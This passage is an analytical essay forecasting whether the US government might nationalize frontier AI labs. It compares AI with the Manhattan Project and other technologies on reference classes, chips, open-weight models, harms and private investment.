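The effective number of cases is one divided by the sum of the squared weights, a standard correction from survey statistics. It falls as the weights become more unequal, because a forecaster who puts nearly all the weight on one case mostly ignores the others. In the last column, this number replaces n, and k comes from the weighted frequency. A forecaster who is certain that the bomb is the right comparison gives it a weight of 1 and gets 67 percent again. Under this rule, confidence in the comparison can't raise the forecast above that figure, because the bomb is still only one case.

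Two forecasters who agree on every fact in the five histories can therefore end up at 20 and 80 percent because they disagree about how similar each case is to AGI. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that scientific consensus will trigger a government project, as he thinks it did for the bomb, which suggests giving the Manhattan Project a high weight. Convergence Analysis argues in *Soft Nationalization* that AI is unlike nuclear research because it has more than $1 trillion in private funding, tens of thousands of participants and effects throughout the economy. That suggests a low weight, but the objection also counts against some of the other cases, since computing in 1946 and genetic engineering in 1973 had no trillion-dollar industries either.

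Counting cases equally still means choosing weights for them, and leaving a case out gives it a weight of zero. As *Multitudinous outside views* points out, forecasters need some idea of similarity before they can choose a reference class.

The choice of weights changes the forecast less when several cases had the outcome. If the question is whether the state led the first development, the bomb, the internet and spaceflight all qualify, and the same three weights on the bomb give 60, 75 and 90 percent. A forecaster who can't defend a precise weight might therefore prefer to forecast this kind of outcome, as long as nobody later quotes the result as the probability of nationalization.

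### Five cases from one country

One in five is compatible with very different underlying frequencies. Under Laplace's assumptions, there is a 90 percent chance that the true frequency is between 6 and 58 percent.

Even that range is too narrow, because it assumes that the five cases are independent. They all began within about 35 years, under the same constitution, and four of them were tied to the Cold War. Sputnik led Washington to create both ARPA and NASA, and ENIAC's first big job was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb. If shared causes mean that the five cases are worth only two independent ones, the count becomes 0.4 takeovers in two cases, and the rule of succession gives 35 percent instead of 29. The forecast rises because there is less evidence to move it from its 50 percent starting point, not because the history has become more favorable to a takeover.

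The forecast also depends on how the cases are divided. The internet is a network of computers, and the Pentagon paid for much of the early work on both, so one could treat them as a single case. That leaves one takeover in four cases, which raises the forecast to 33 percent. Dividing the cases more finely lowers it. Of the fourteen rows in the earlier table, only atomic weapons were a state monopoly thirty years after the government became involved, which gives 2/16, or about 13 percent. The forecast also changes with the date used, since the state owned or monopolized seven of the fourteen at the start, which gives 50 percent, but only four thirty years later, which gives 31 percent.

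Forecasters also have to decide when a technology begins. The airplane counts as a private invention if they start with the Wright brothers, but if they start with the mass production of warplanes in the 1940s, it counts as an industry in which the government directed most of the work.

Some cases are on a list only because of how they turned out. The table includes the railways, telephones and radio because the government took control of them in the First World War. Counting only those three gives 4/5, or 80 percent, which is as misleading as counting only three companies that the government left alone.

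All five cases are American, and other countries' records look quite different. The Soviet state owned the laboratories and factories in every one of these fields, so counting state ownership gives five in five, for a forecast of 86 percent. (The Soviet Union never built a nationwide civilian network like the American one, so a stricter count gives four in four, for a forecast of 83 percent.) But the state also owned the bakeries, so its ownership of rocket factories is evidence about the Soviet system and almost none about how governments treat strategic technology in particular. If the outcome is nationalization of private firms, the Soviet count drops to none in five, because the Bolsheviks had nationalized industry decades before these technologies existed.

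Britain is more interesting for a forecast about a democracy. The state built the bomb itself, and the Post Office owned the telephone lines that any computer network would need. The government encouraged the main computer makers to merge in 1968 but took only a minority stake in the merged company. It also took a minority stake in the biotechnology company Celltech in 1980. In 1977, however, with Britain at peace, Parliament nationalized the country's largest aircraft and missile makers, solvent private firms that also built satellites. The Labour government had promised public ownership in its manifesto, and its Conservative successor began selling the shares in 1981.

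Britain saw a true nationalization in one of the five fields, space, but not in nuclear weapons. That gives a forecast of 29 percent, compared with 14 percent from the American cases. Counting full state ownership, whether or not it began with a takeover, raises the British count to three of five and the forecast to 57 percent. Including minority stakes raises the count to five of five and the forecast to 86 percent. The technologies were much the same in both countries, but one of Britain's two main parties believed in public ownership of industry.

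Pooling countries to get a bigger sample can make the forecast worse. There was a legal monopoly in one of five American cases and in all five Soviet cases, where private industry was illegal. Pooled, that is six in ten, which Laplace's rule of succession converts to a forecast of 58 percent, a figure that describes neither country.

### Each side brings its own reference class

Forecasting from a reference class works well when the class is obvious. Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023) quotes an interview in which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recalls writing a school textbook with a group who all expected to finish in about two years. When he asked the group's curriculum expert how similar groups had done, the expert realized that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had taken at least seven years. For harder problems, Kahneman suggests looking at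 more than one class. If the classes agree, the answer is probably about right, but the forecaster has more thinking to do if they disagree, as they clearly do for nationalization of AI.

In an argument, each side can pick the reference class that suits it. Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, describes how this happens in court. A woman gets cancer after a chemical spill and has to show that the spill doubled her risk. Her lawyer compares her with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer, so that her normal risk looks small. The company's lawyer compares her with smokers, because she smokes. Neither lawyer would risk an outrageous class in front of a jury, so both classes are plausible and the jury's common sense doesn't help much in choosing between them. A class defined by everything known about her would contain only her, so it would provide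 no statistics.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls the same habit "reference class tennis" in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. His example is a forecast about AI that improves itself. One blogger grouped the forecast with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly never come true. The economist Robin Hanson compared such AI with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and predicted an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a class, he would choose the origin of life and the beginning of human design. Whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterward that their class was right.

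Yudkowsky prefers to reason about causes. He trusts past frequencies only when the old cases resemble the new one as closely as they resemble each other. For example, a student who always finishes homework a day before the deadline can expect to do so again. Hanson thinks this is too strict, and wrote in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005) that there are many useful ways to compare less uniform cases. In reply to Yudkowsky's later post, he said the important thing was how well grounded each side's abstractions are. The five American technologies fail Yudkowsky's test, since none was already a huge private business when the government first took an interest. They are usable under Hanson's standard if the feature that groups them has a good record of predicting who ends up in control.

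Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, says the principled choice is the class of cases that share all the relevant features with the new one. A feature is relevant if it correlates with the outcome. His example is a Nigerian smuggler who also collected tolls on a bridge. To estimate how much heroin he had carried through a New York airport, a court used the amounts found on other Nigerian smugglers there. It didn't use toll collectors, because nobody thinks that collecting tolls affects how much heroin a person carries.

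One difficulty in applying this to AI is that only one of the five cases ended in a takeover, so every feature unique to the bomb correlates perfectly with the outcome, including irrelevant ones such as its project being named after part of New York City. The forecaster can't identify the relevant features from the data alone and has to argue for them from knowledge of how governments behave. Franklin accepts such arguments but wants experts or cross-examination to test them.

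The other difficulty is that the ideal class is probably empty. No past American technology was at once a potentially decisive weapon, an input to the whole economy and an established private business. Franklin compares this problem to guessing whether a Texan philosopher is a millionaire if nearly all Texans were millionaires, hardly any philosophers were, and nobody had figures for Texan philosophers. He calls the problem unsolved. The philosopher Paul Thorn disagrees, arguing in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* that one can still draw a conclusion from two conflicting classes.

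A forecaster can at least state a criterion before looking at the outcomes, explain why it should affect who gets control, and include every case that meets it. One possible class is "technologies that American officials thought might decide a major war", which includes the bomb, heavy bombers and the SAGE air defense network. Only the bomb became a legal monopoly, and one case in three gives an estimate of 40 percent. Another is "private industries that were already running when officials came to see them as vital or dangerous", which includes the railways, telephones and radio in the First World War, and biotechnology after the Soviet defector's revelations in 1989. The government took temporary control of three of the four and kept none, which gives 67 percent for temporary control and 17 percent for lasting control. Both lists are surely incomplete, but they were harder to rig than a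 list of favorite precedents, and neither clearly supports either side.

Readers comparing two forecasts have an easier task than the forecasters, because they only need to decide which of the two reference classes is better, not find the best possible one. Cheng makes the same point about courts.

### When one close case beats an average

People who rely on the Manhattan Project can reasonably object that one closely matching case is a better guide than an average of several looser ones. An appraiser pricing an apartment would rather know what the identical one downstairs sold for last month than the average price of five assorted buildings. If AGI really is like the bomb, adding insulin and communications satellites to the set of cases makes the forecast worse.

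The reply is sometimes right, but it works better for prices than for yes-or-no events. Suppose that AGI and the bomb had exactly the same chance of a takeover, 70 percent, and that the other four technologies each had a 10 percent chance. A forecast based on the bomb alone can only be 0 or 100 percent, so its typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 46 percentage points. The simple share across all five cases has a typical error of 50 points, so the single case is slightly more accurate. If the other four each had a 30 percent chance, the simple share would be more accurate, with a typical error of 38 points, even though the bomb is a perfect match for AGI and the other four are poor matches.

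Thorn argues in *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes* that preferring the narrower class is the best policy when its frequencies are known exactly. A class containing one event doesn't meet that condition.

A single case is more useful when historians know enough about it to say whether it could easily have gone the other way. If history were rerun from 1945, Congress would probably give the government a monopoly on the bomb again. The main fight in Congress in 1945 and 1946 was over whether soldiers or civilians should control atomic energy, and there was little support for leaving bombs to private companies. The ban on private power reactors was less secure, since Congress lifted it after eight years.

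The cases also have to resemble each other in whatever caused the outcome, which is harder to show. Apartments in the same building share most of what determines their price. The bomb and AGI may share military importance, but the bomb had no private industry behind it in 1946. A forecaster who gives the bomb a weight of 0.8 has to argue that Congress would have passed the same law even if a private industry had existed.

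## Compare AI and nuclear weapons as technologies

How much weight the bomb deserves in a forecast about AGI depends partly on how closely the two technologies resemble each other. A resemblance matters only if it helps explain why the US government kept the bomb for itself. Their shared origin in published academic research doesn't, for example, because genetic engineering had the same origin and private companies were soon selling it. Five features of the bomb do seem relevant: it was a finished weapon, it needed scarce materials, rivals took years to copy it, a single one could destroy a city, and anyone could tell whether it had worked.

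### A finished weapon or a general input

A nuclear bomb has almost no use except war, so civilians lost no tool they relied on when Congress reserved it for the state in 1946. Tabarrok argued in 2024 that AI is different. He accepts Aschenbrenner's main premises that investment in AI will grow enormously, that this will be enough to produce AGI, and that AGI will be essential to military competition. But he thinks the same premises would have led people to predict a state project for electricity, which spread quickly, made the countries that had it much stronger than those that didn't, and is needed to build any tank or missile. The United States never had such a project. Tabarrok says the same of steel, explosives, computing and the internet, which the government mostly buys like any other customer.

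Tabarrok argues that a state can protect a military secret by controlling only the last few steps of production. The B-2 bomber depends on electricity and jet engines, but a rival with both still can't build one without the blueprints and the engineers. Tabarrok expects AI to work the same way. Data centers would supply general intelligence to everyone, and the armed forces would combine it with secret plans and data that they already know how to guard. Aschenbrenner compares the secrets of AGI to the blueprints for the B-21 bomber and the Columbia-class submarine, but Tabarrok points out that much of the supply chain for both is private and open.

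Other writers had already compared AI to electricity. CNAS's *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) puts AI closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to a nuclear device. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe also treat AI as a technology that will improve most existing weapons. They contrast it with nuclear technology, which has a narrow range of uses and whose facilities outsiders can observe.

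Britain and France both nationalized their electricity industries within a few years after the Second World War, which weakens electricity as an example. They did so for economic and political reasons, and had no secret to protect. So Tabarrok's argument counts against a takeover for military secrecy, but a government could still take over a general input for other reasons.

Aschenbrenner's defenders reasonably reply that Washington will look for a step it can stop China from copying. Advanced chips and the huge clusters that train models are better candidates than the software that turns a model into a useful agent, which a few engineers can write in a few months. American export controls already target the chips and clusters. The results of spending on them end up in the model weights, so a government that relied on this bottleneck would also want to guard the weights and the researchers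 who know how to train models more cheaply. The bomb had a similar bottleneck in the production of uranium-235 or plutonium, but electricity never had one.

Tabarrok places the difficult step at the end, in the secret military application, while his critics place it earlier, in the training. One way to decide between them is to see how much a user has to add to a model before it can do something dangerous. In 2024 the evidence favored Tabarrok, because the added software seemed to matter more than the model. In an example he borrowed from Aschenbrenner, GPT-4 solved only about 2 percent of the problems in SWE-bench, a test of real software repairs, and the agent software Devin raised the figure to between 14 and 23 percent.

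Models now need much less of it. By the end of 2025, leading models could solve more than 70 percent of the problems in a cleaned-up version of the test using mini-SWE-agent, a program of about 100 lines, although some models' training data probably included some of the problems. According to the AI newsletter Interconnects, the US government's testers and the research organization Epoch AI both run their coding tests with little more than a command line and a loop. In the newsletter's view, such tests give an incomplete picture because developers train their models to work with richer tools.

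Hacking provides the most direct evidence against Tabarrok. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its research, includes an October 2026 study of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The researchers gave the model Firefox security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users. For six releases of Firefox, the model turned the fixes into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim, for roughly $1,000 each. Such an attack is very nearly a finished weapon, and producing it did not require a secret last step by a defense ministry.

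Tabarrok still looks right about most other military uses. A drone swarm needs airframes, explosives and radios, and a biological weapon needs a laboratory. A state can control these physical requirements without controlling the model. Capable agents have therefore made AI more like a nuclear weapon when it is used for hacking. They have also made it somewhat more like one in other military uses if they can do the planning and engineering that used to require a staff of experts.

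### Fissile material, chips and power

Uranium-235 makes up only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium, which is why the Manhattan Project needed the large plants at Oak Ridge. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium and the Nagasaki bomb about 6 kilograms of plutonium. Better designs can reduce these amounts, but only down to a physical minimum, so a government can control who builds nuclear weapons by controlling the material.

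Advanced chips are AI's nearest equivalent to uranium. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all of the machines that print the finest circuits, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of the leading AI chips. The largest training clusters use as much electricity as a city, so they are hard to hide. In some ways the chip supply chain is narrower than the one for uranium, which already came from mines in both Africa and North America in the 1940s. But much of the chip supply chain lies outside the United States, so the US government can pressure ASML and TSMC to refuse customers but can't nationalize them.

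In their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe write that AI lacks the choke points of technologies that depend on rare materials or specialized factories. They cite DeepSeek, a Chinese company that has continued to develop competitive models despite American restrictions on chip exports. Their claim seems overstated, since few factories are more specialized than the ones that make AI chips, and DeepSeek trained its best-known models on chips from the American company Nvidia. The example is better evidence that export controls let some chips through than that chips don't matter.

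A bigger difference from uranium is that developers need less and less computing to reach a given capability. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capability index and estimates how much computing went into training each model. Two models from 2025 had almost the same score on this index.

| Model | Released | Capability index | Training computing (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 147.4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |
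| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ |

On these figures, DeepSeek used about 1/120 as much computing as xAI had used five months earlier. If uranium worked like that, a bomb like the one dropped on Hiroshima, which contained 64 kilograms of it, would have needed only about half a kilogram by the end of 1945. The ratio could be badly wrong, because Epoch AI calls its estimate for Grok 4 speculative and the two scores have wide margins of error. DeepSeek may also have learned from the outputs of other companies' models, which takes less computing than discovering everything itself. But even a tenfold fall in the computing needed would make controlling chips much less effective than controlling fissile material.

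Chips matter for running models as well as for training them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for the text and code that models produce appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. A small country or a criminal group with a good model could run some copies of it, but not the millions that a large company can. The superintelligence Aschenbrenner describes depends on running enormous numbers of copies, so whoever controls the big data centers would have an advantage even if everyone had the same model. However, Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the best performance available a year or less earlier.

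Chips also go out of date in a few years, while plutonium lasts for millennia. A country that can't buy new chips will soon fall behind, so export controls are more effective on chips than they would be on a material that buyers could stockpile.

To nationalize AGI, officials would have to take control of the chips before the technology spread. If an AI system able to do many office jobs alarmed the US government, and a system able to do AI research by itself would need a hundred times more computing power, the government might have years to take control of the large clusters. If the same system could do both, or if enough chips were already in use around the world, a takeover would come after the technology had spread.

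Controlling fissile material let the government determine whether anyone could build a bomb, whereas controlling chips would let it determine who has the most capable AI this year and who can use it on the largest scale.

### Stolen secrets and published models

The American nuclear monopoly lasted 49 months, from the first American test to the first Soviet test on August 29, 1949. Soviet spies at Los Alamos, including the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, had passed on details of the plutonium bomb, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy. Historians usually credit the spies with saving Soviet scientists a year or two. Even with the design, the Soviet Union still had to find uranium, build reactors and produce the plutonium, which was the hardest part of the work.

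Stealing a model's weights is closer to stealing a finished bomb than to stealing its drawings, because the thief needs chips to run the model but doesn't have to repeat the training. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. This gives a government a stronger reason to guard AI labs than it had to guard Los Alamos, although it can guard a lab without owning it.

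Vermeer concludes from the nuclear record that the government couldn't recover a secret once it had leaked, and that a determined country could always do the research itself. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons therefore focused on things inspectors can count, such as fissile material and missiles. He also writes that American officials kept thinking of themselves as sole owners of the technology for years after this stopped being plausible, and that sole ownership of frontier AI might be just as unrealistic.

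AI also spreads in a way that the bomb never did, because some companies publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Researchers measure how far these "open-weight" models lag behind the best closed models, whose weights are private, by checking how long ago the closed models had the same score.

| Who measured it | What they measured | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability | October 2025 | About 3 months |
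| Epoch AI | General capability | May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

According to Epoch AI, the four months correspond to 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The range for hacking comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026. On short tasks, the model performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it was closer to Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous November. AISI had earlier found a lag of 6 to 10 months, so the gap in hacking seems to have narrowed while the general gap grew slightly.

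The gap between open and closed models may be larger than public benchmarks suggest. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. CAISI, the US government's testing center, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking abilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was well behind the best closed American models. Companies also have unreleased models that outsiders can't test.

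Even if open-weight models lag the frontier by eight months, double Epoch AI's estimate, that is about a sixth of the time the Soviet Union took to test a bomb after the first American test. If the US government seized every American frontier lab tomorrow, anyone could probably download models as good as today's best within a year. The government couldn't recall those models or make users obey its rules. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that users can easily bypass the safeguards on such models because no company controls access to them.

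The spread of AI models makes a lasting state monopoly harder to achieve, but some of that spread depends on decisions that could change. Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models, and one of them, Alibaba, already offers its large Qwen3-Max model only through a paid service. If the rest did the same, foreign governments and small companies would have to develop their own models or steal one. A short lead could also become more valuable. Aschenbrenner expects AI to speed up AI research, and if he is right, four months could eventually bring as much progress as several years do now. Officials who believed this might try to create a monopoly even if it wouldn't last.

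### How much harm one person or state could do

At least 70,000 people had died from the Hiroshima bomb by the end of 1945. When Congress debated atomic energy in 1946, nobody had to argue that the technology was dangerous. Vermeer thinks the bombings, later weapons tests and accidents such as Chernobyl made the public fear nuclear technology more than it might ever fear AI. He also found that scenarios of an AI catastrophe were much less precise than scenarios of nuclear war, which makes it harder for officials to agree on a response.

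The evidence on AI has become more concrete since 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic both have published policies that require stricter safeguards for models that might cross thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic applied such safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help someone with a basic scientific education make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology. Both companies called this a precaution, and neither claimed to have shown that a beginner could make a weapon with its model's help.

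The evidence on hacking is stronger because testers can let a model attack a simulated target and see what happens. AISI reports that in April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began. These jumps prompted warnings in several countries.

None of these results comes close to showing that an AI model can destroy a city. Most of the damage from hacking is financial, and victims can usually repair it, although an attack on hospitals or power grids could kill people. An engineered disease could kill more people than a nuclear bomb, but the thresholds measure how much a model helps a person, who would still have to do the laboratory work.

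Aschenbrenner's forecast depends on AGI being a weapon that decides wars between great powers. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that it would be. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AGI wouldn't let a country destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a single attack, or defend itself perfectly against them. The attacker could never test such a complicated plan in real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect them from networks and find other ways to deliver them. Even a country with a huge lead in AI would therefore not dare to invade a nuclear power. Aschenbrenner could reply that a superintelligence might find methods nobody has thought of, and there is no way to test that in advance.

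Fearon worries more that AGI will help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction or undermine societies from within. This matters for a forecast because the two dangers call for different kinds of state control. Governments have a reason to own a weapon that decides wars and keep everyone else away from it, but if a tool lets thousands of people cause serious damage, they have a reason to control access to it, for example by licensing developers and checking users, as they do for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Most of the evidence so far is about the second danger.

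Officials' beliefs about AI may matter more than the facts. The defense analyst Karl Mueller, also writing in the collection, warns that leaders who think a rival is about to get a decisive weapon may act on that belief even if the weapon is impossible. The Manhattan Project began partly out of fear of a German bomb that was nowhere near completion. Even forecasters who find Fearon's argument convincing therefore need to consider whether the White House finds it convincing too.

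### A clear finish line

On July 16, 1945, the Manhattan Project exploded a plutonium bomb in the New Mexico desert in the Trinity test. Everyone on the project then knew that it had succeeded. In their 2019 essay *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, Martin and Halina contrast this with AGI, for which researchers have no agreed test. They point out that scientists who study animals can't agree on what counts as general intelligence either. Systems that play chess or recognize faces do have clear measures of success, but each is a separate project with its own goal.

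The Manhattan Project had a clear goal, so Groves could direct thousands of people toward it, and Congress could later define what it was forbidding. Neither would be easy with AGI. Scores on Epoch AI's index rise by a few points at a time, and no score marks the arrival of AGI. Lawmakers could set a threshold for the amount of computing used in training, as President Biden did in 2023 when he required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. On Epoch AI's estimates, that threshold would cover Grok 4 but not DeepSeek-V3.2, which is about equally capable.

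Officials could set clearer thresholds for particular dangers. For example, a model either breaks into a simulated network or fails to, so a law could apply to any model that passes such a hacking test. This kind of threshold would suit licensing or a ban on release. It would be less suitable as the goal of a crash program, because the test would keep changing as attackers and defenders improved.

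The other four differences in the essay by Martin and Halina are about what made a crash program possible.

Martin and Halina's least convincing claim is that physicists had done the hard scientific work before the project started. Chemists discovered fission in December 1938 and first identified plutonium in 1941. In 1944, scientists at Los Alamos found that plutonium from the reactors would go off too early in the simple gun-type bomb they had planned, and had to reorganize the laboratory around a much harder design. Martin and Halina are right that nobody understands the principles of intelligence, but AI companies have since made rapid progress without that understanding, by training larger models on more data with more computing power. In this respect the two efforts are more alike than the essay suggests, because engineers in both went ahead while important scientific questions were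 still open.

Martin and Halina make a stronger point about the researchers. Many of Europe's best physicists had fled to the United States in the 1930s, and the war gave most of the relevant experts a single goal. AI researchers work for competing companies with different aims, and Martin and Halina doubt that those who call for an AI Manhattan Project would want these researchers isolated in a secret laboratory. They also wrote, before the current investment boom, that no AI program came near the Manhattan Project's budget and that nothing about AI created the urgency that Nazi Germany did.

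Martin and Halina accept only one similarity between AI and nuclear weapons, which is that building the technology is different from managing it well. In June 1945 a group of physicists in Chicago wrote the Franck Report, which warned of an arms race and urged the government not to use the bomb against Japan without first demonstrating it. The government used it anyway. Martin and Halina expect political and military leaders to decide how to use AI too, whatever its inventors want. This is a good reason to expect the state to control military uses of AI, but the government did not need to own contractors such as DuPont to overrule the physicists in 1945.

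Like Tabarrok, they think electricity is a better comparison. But they emphasize that the electrical grid was privately owned at first, grew piece by piece amid arguments over who should control it, and couldn't work on a large scale until governments regulated it. A forecaster who accepted both his argument and theirs would predict heavy regulation of private AI companies.

### Comparisons with more than one technology

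In the Belfer Center's 2017 report *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, Greg Allen and Taniel Chan compared AI with nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biotechnology. They assessed each technology's destructive potential, cost, complexity, overlap between civilian and military uses, and difficulty of monitoring. They warned that AI could be a worst case because it could be highly destructive, its military and civilian uses overlap heavily, and governments would struggle to monitor it. Its cost and complexity might also be low, at least for people who build on others' work.

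In Allen and Chan's profile, AI shares the bomb's danger but lacks the barriers that made the bomb controllable. It is closer to cyber weapons in cost and complexity. The profile is still largely accurate, although it was written before the first large language models. Training the best models has become extremely expensive, but getting a slightly older one costs almost nothing.

They also proposed three goals for American policy: keeping the country's technological lead, supporting peaceful and commercial use, and reducing the risk of catastrophe. Taking over the labs might serve the first and third goals, but it would probably hinder commercial use.

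Vermeer argues that which past model of governance would suit AI depends on how AI develops, and he describes three possible futures. Of his four historical cases, only nuclear technology combines serious risks, both military and civilian uses, high barriers to entry and physical assets that governments can control. Encryption also has serious risks and both kinds of use, but anyone can develop it and it involves few physical assets that governments could control.

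| If AI turns out to have | The closest model is | Governments would probably |
|---|---|---|
| Serious risks, high costs and physical assets that governments can monitor | Nuclear technology | Agree on shared controls, perhaps with an international agency |
| Minimal risks | The internet | Leave most decisions to private groups that set standards |
| Serious risks but few barriers to entry | Genetic engineering | Work with researchers and companies on common rules |

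For the third future, he warns against copying the American controls on encryption, which set national security against economic interests.

The evidence from 2026 fits the first future for the newest models and the third for models several months old. A few companies control the newest models, which require scarce chips, but comparable open-weight models follow within months. The hacking results make the second future hard to defend. A government that followed Vermeer's advice would therefore need one policy for frontier models and another for less advanced ones, and owning the labs would help only with frontier models.

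Vermeer mostly has in mind international controls like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. In his scheme, even a perfect match between AI and nuclear technology would therefore not imply nationalization. Vaynman and Volpe don't think such controls could work for AI, because an inspector who examined a leading AI model could learn military and commercial secrets, while one in a nuclear power plant learns little about a country's other weapons. If they are right, governments that fear each other's AI will find it harder to agree on limits, so each will have more reason to keep its own work secret.

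The table below summarizes the technical comparison. "Toward" means a feature makes AI more like the bomb in a way that favors state ownership or monopoly, and "away" means the opposite. Confidence is in the direction, based on evidence available in late 2026. Some features have two rows because the evidence points both ways. The rows aren't equally important, so counting them won't produce a probability.

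| Feature | Direction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Finished weapon: hacking | Toward, because models now need little added software | Medium |
| Finished weapon: other military uses | Away, because states can control the last steps | Medium |
| Scarce inputs: training and running the most capable models | Toward, because few companies can supply the chips | Medium |
| Scarce inputs: repeating what older models could do | Away, because the computing required keeps falling | High |
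| Secrecy: theft of model weights | Toward, but mainly as a reason for tighter security | Medium |
| Secrecy: published models | Away, because the lag is months instead of years | High for now, lower if companies stop publishing |
| Scale of harm | Slightly toward, though most evidence favors controlling access over ownership | Low |
| Clear finish line | Away, because nobody agrees on a test for AGI | High |

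## Compare the money, ownership, politics and law

Two technologies can matter about equally in war and end up with different owners. In the First World War, the United States needed railways to move troops and nitrates to make explosives. The railways already had private owners, and Congress returned the lines to them in 1920. No American company made synthetic nitrates on the scale the Army wanted, so President Wilson had the government build a dam and factories at Muscle Shoals, on the Tennessee River. Henry Ford bid for the factories in 1921 and promised cheap fertilizer and a million jobs, according to Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI*. Congress turned him down, and Muscle Shoals later became part of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company.

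The railways had shareholders who wanted their companies back, while Muscle Shoals and the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford had none. So even if AI turned out to be as decisive in war as the bomb, circumstances such as ownership could still keep the labs private.

### Private money and private customers

After the oil shocks of the 1970s, the US government spent heavily on energy research. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, by the Congressional Research Service, puts the total at $118 billion in 2008 dollars over 35 years, more than five times the cost of the Manhattan Project. But the results had to attract private buyers, who could buy oil instead. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which Congress set up to back plants that industry thought too risky, closed in 1986 after energy prices fell. The Manhattan Project didn't have this problem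 because the government was the bomb's only customer.

AI labs have plenty of customers besides governments. Anthropic had annualized revenue of $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* cites the company's prospectus as saying that government contracts bring in less than 1 percent of its revenue.

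At its peak, the Manhattan Project's annual spending was 0.4 percent of GDP, which would be nearly $130 billion in today's economy of about $32 trillion. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to Financial Times figures that Tom's Hardware published after the companies' first-quarter results. That is about 2.3 percent of GDP, between five and six times the Manhattan Project's share. This figure overstates their spending on AI in the United States, because they build some of their data centers abroad and use some for ordinary cloud services. But even a third of it would be nearly double the Manhattan Project's share. The planned investment is also more than three times the federal government's whole research budget, which Schneier and Sanders put at $200 billion.

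Private investors have therefore removed one reason for a state project. Aschenbrenner expected AGI to need about a trillion dollars of investment a year. In 2025 The New Atlantis noted that this was ten times the planned annual spending on Stargate, a private data center project newly announced by OpenAI and its partners. One year later, four companies were planning to invest almost three-quarters of a trillion dollars in one year without an appropriation from Congress.

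The other reason for a state project is control, which private investment makes more pressing because it brings powerful systems sooner and makes the companies harder to direct. The firms that built Oak Ridge could not have sold enriched uranium to anyone but the government, whereas a lab that gets less than 1 percent of its revenue from the government can refuse a contract without losing much. Officials who want to direct such a lab can't rely on being its best customer, so they need legal powers. The investment boom also makes it more expensive for the government to own the labs. It is probably evidence against a federally funded crash program and weaker evidence for compulsory rules.

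### Buying or seizing a trillion-dollar company

In 2024 Convergence Analysis expected the labs to stay private. Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion, so buying them whole seemed financially and logistically implausible. Taking only their AI labs would also be difficult, because the labs are closely tied to the rest of each business and shareholders would fight the plan in court and in Congress. Many versions of a takeover would also have to include Nvidia, which then had about 80 percent of the AI chip market and was worth $3 trillion. The group saw politics as another obstacle, because American officials have generally preferred private competition since the 1980s and many think it explains the country's lead in AI.

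Some readers of the proposal replied that this reasoning treats AI as an ordinary technology. One argued that the outcome depends mainly on how worried the government becomes, because a sufficiently alarmed government would solve the legal and economic problems and either nationalize the labs or do something similar in practice. Convergence Analysis answered that owning a lab is different from controlling it. It said officials mostly want control over military uses and over what reaches China, and ownership might add little to that. It also thought officials could take three to five years to become as alarmed as AI researchers, and would try many smaller measures in the meantime.

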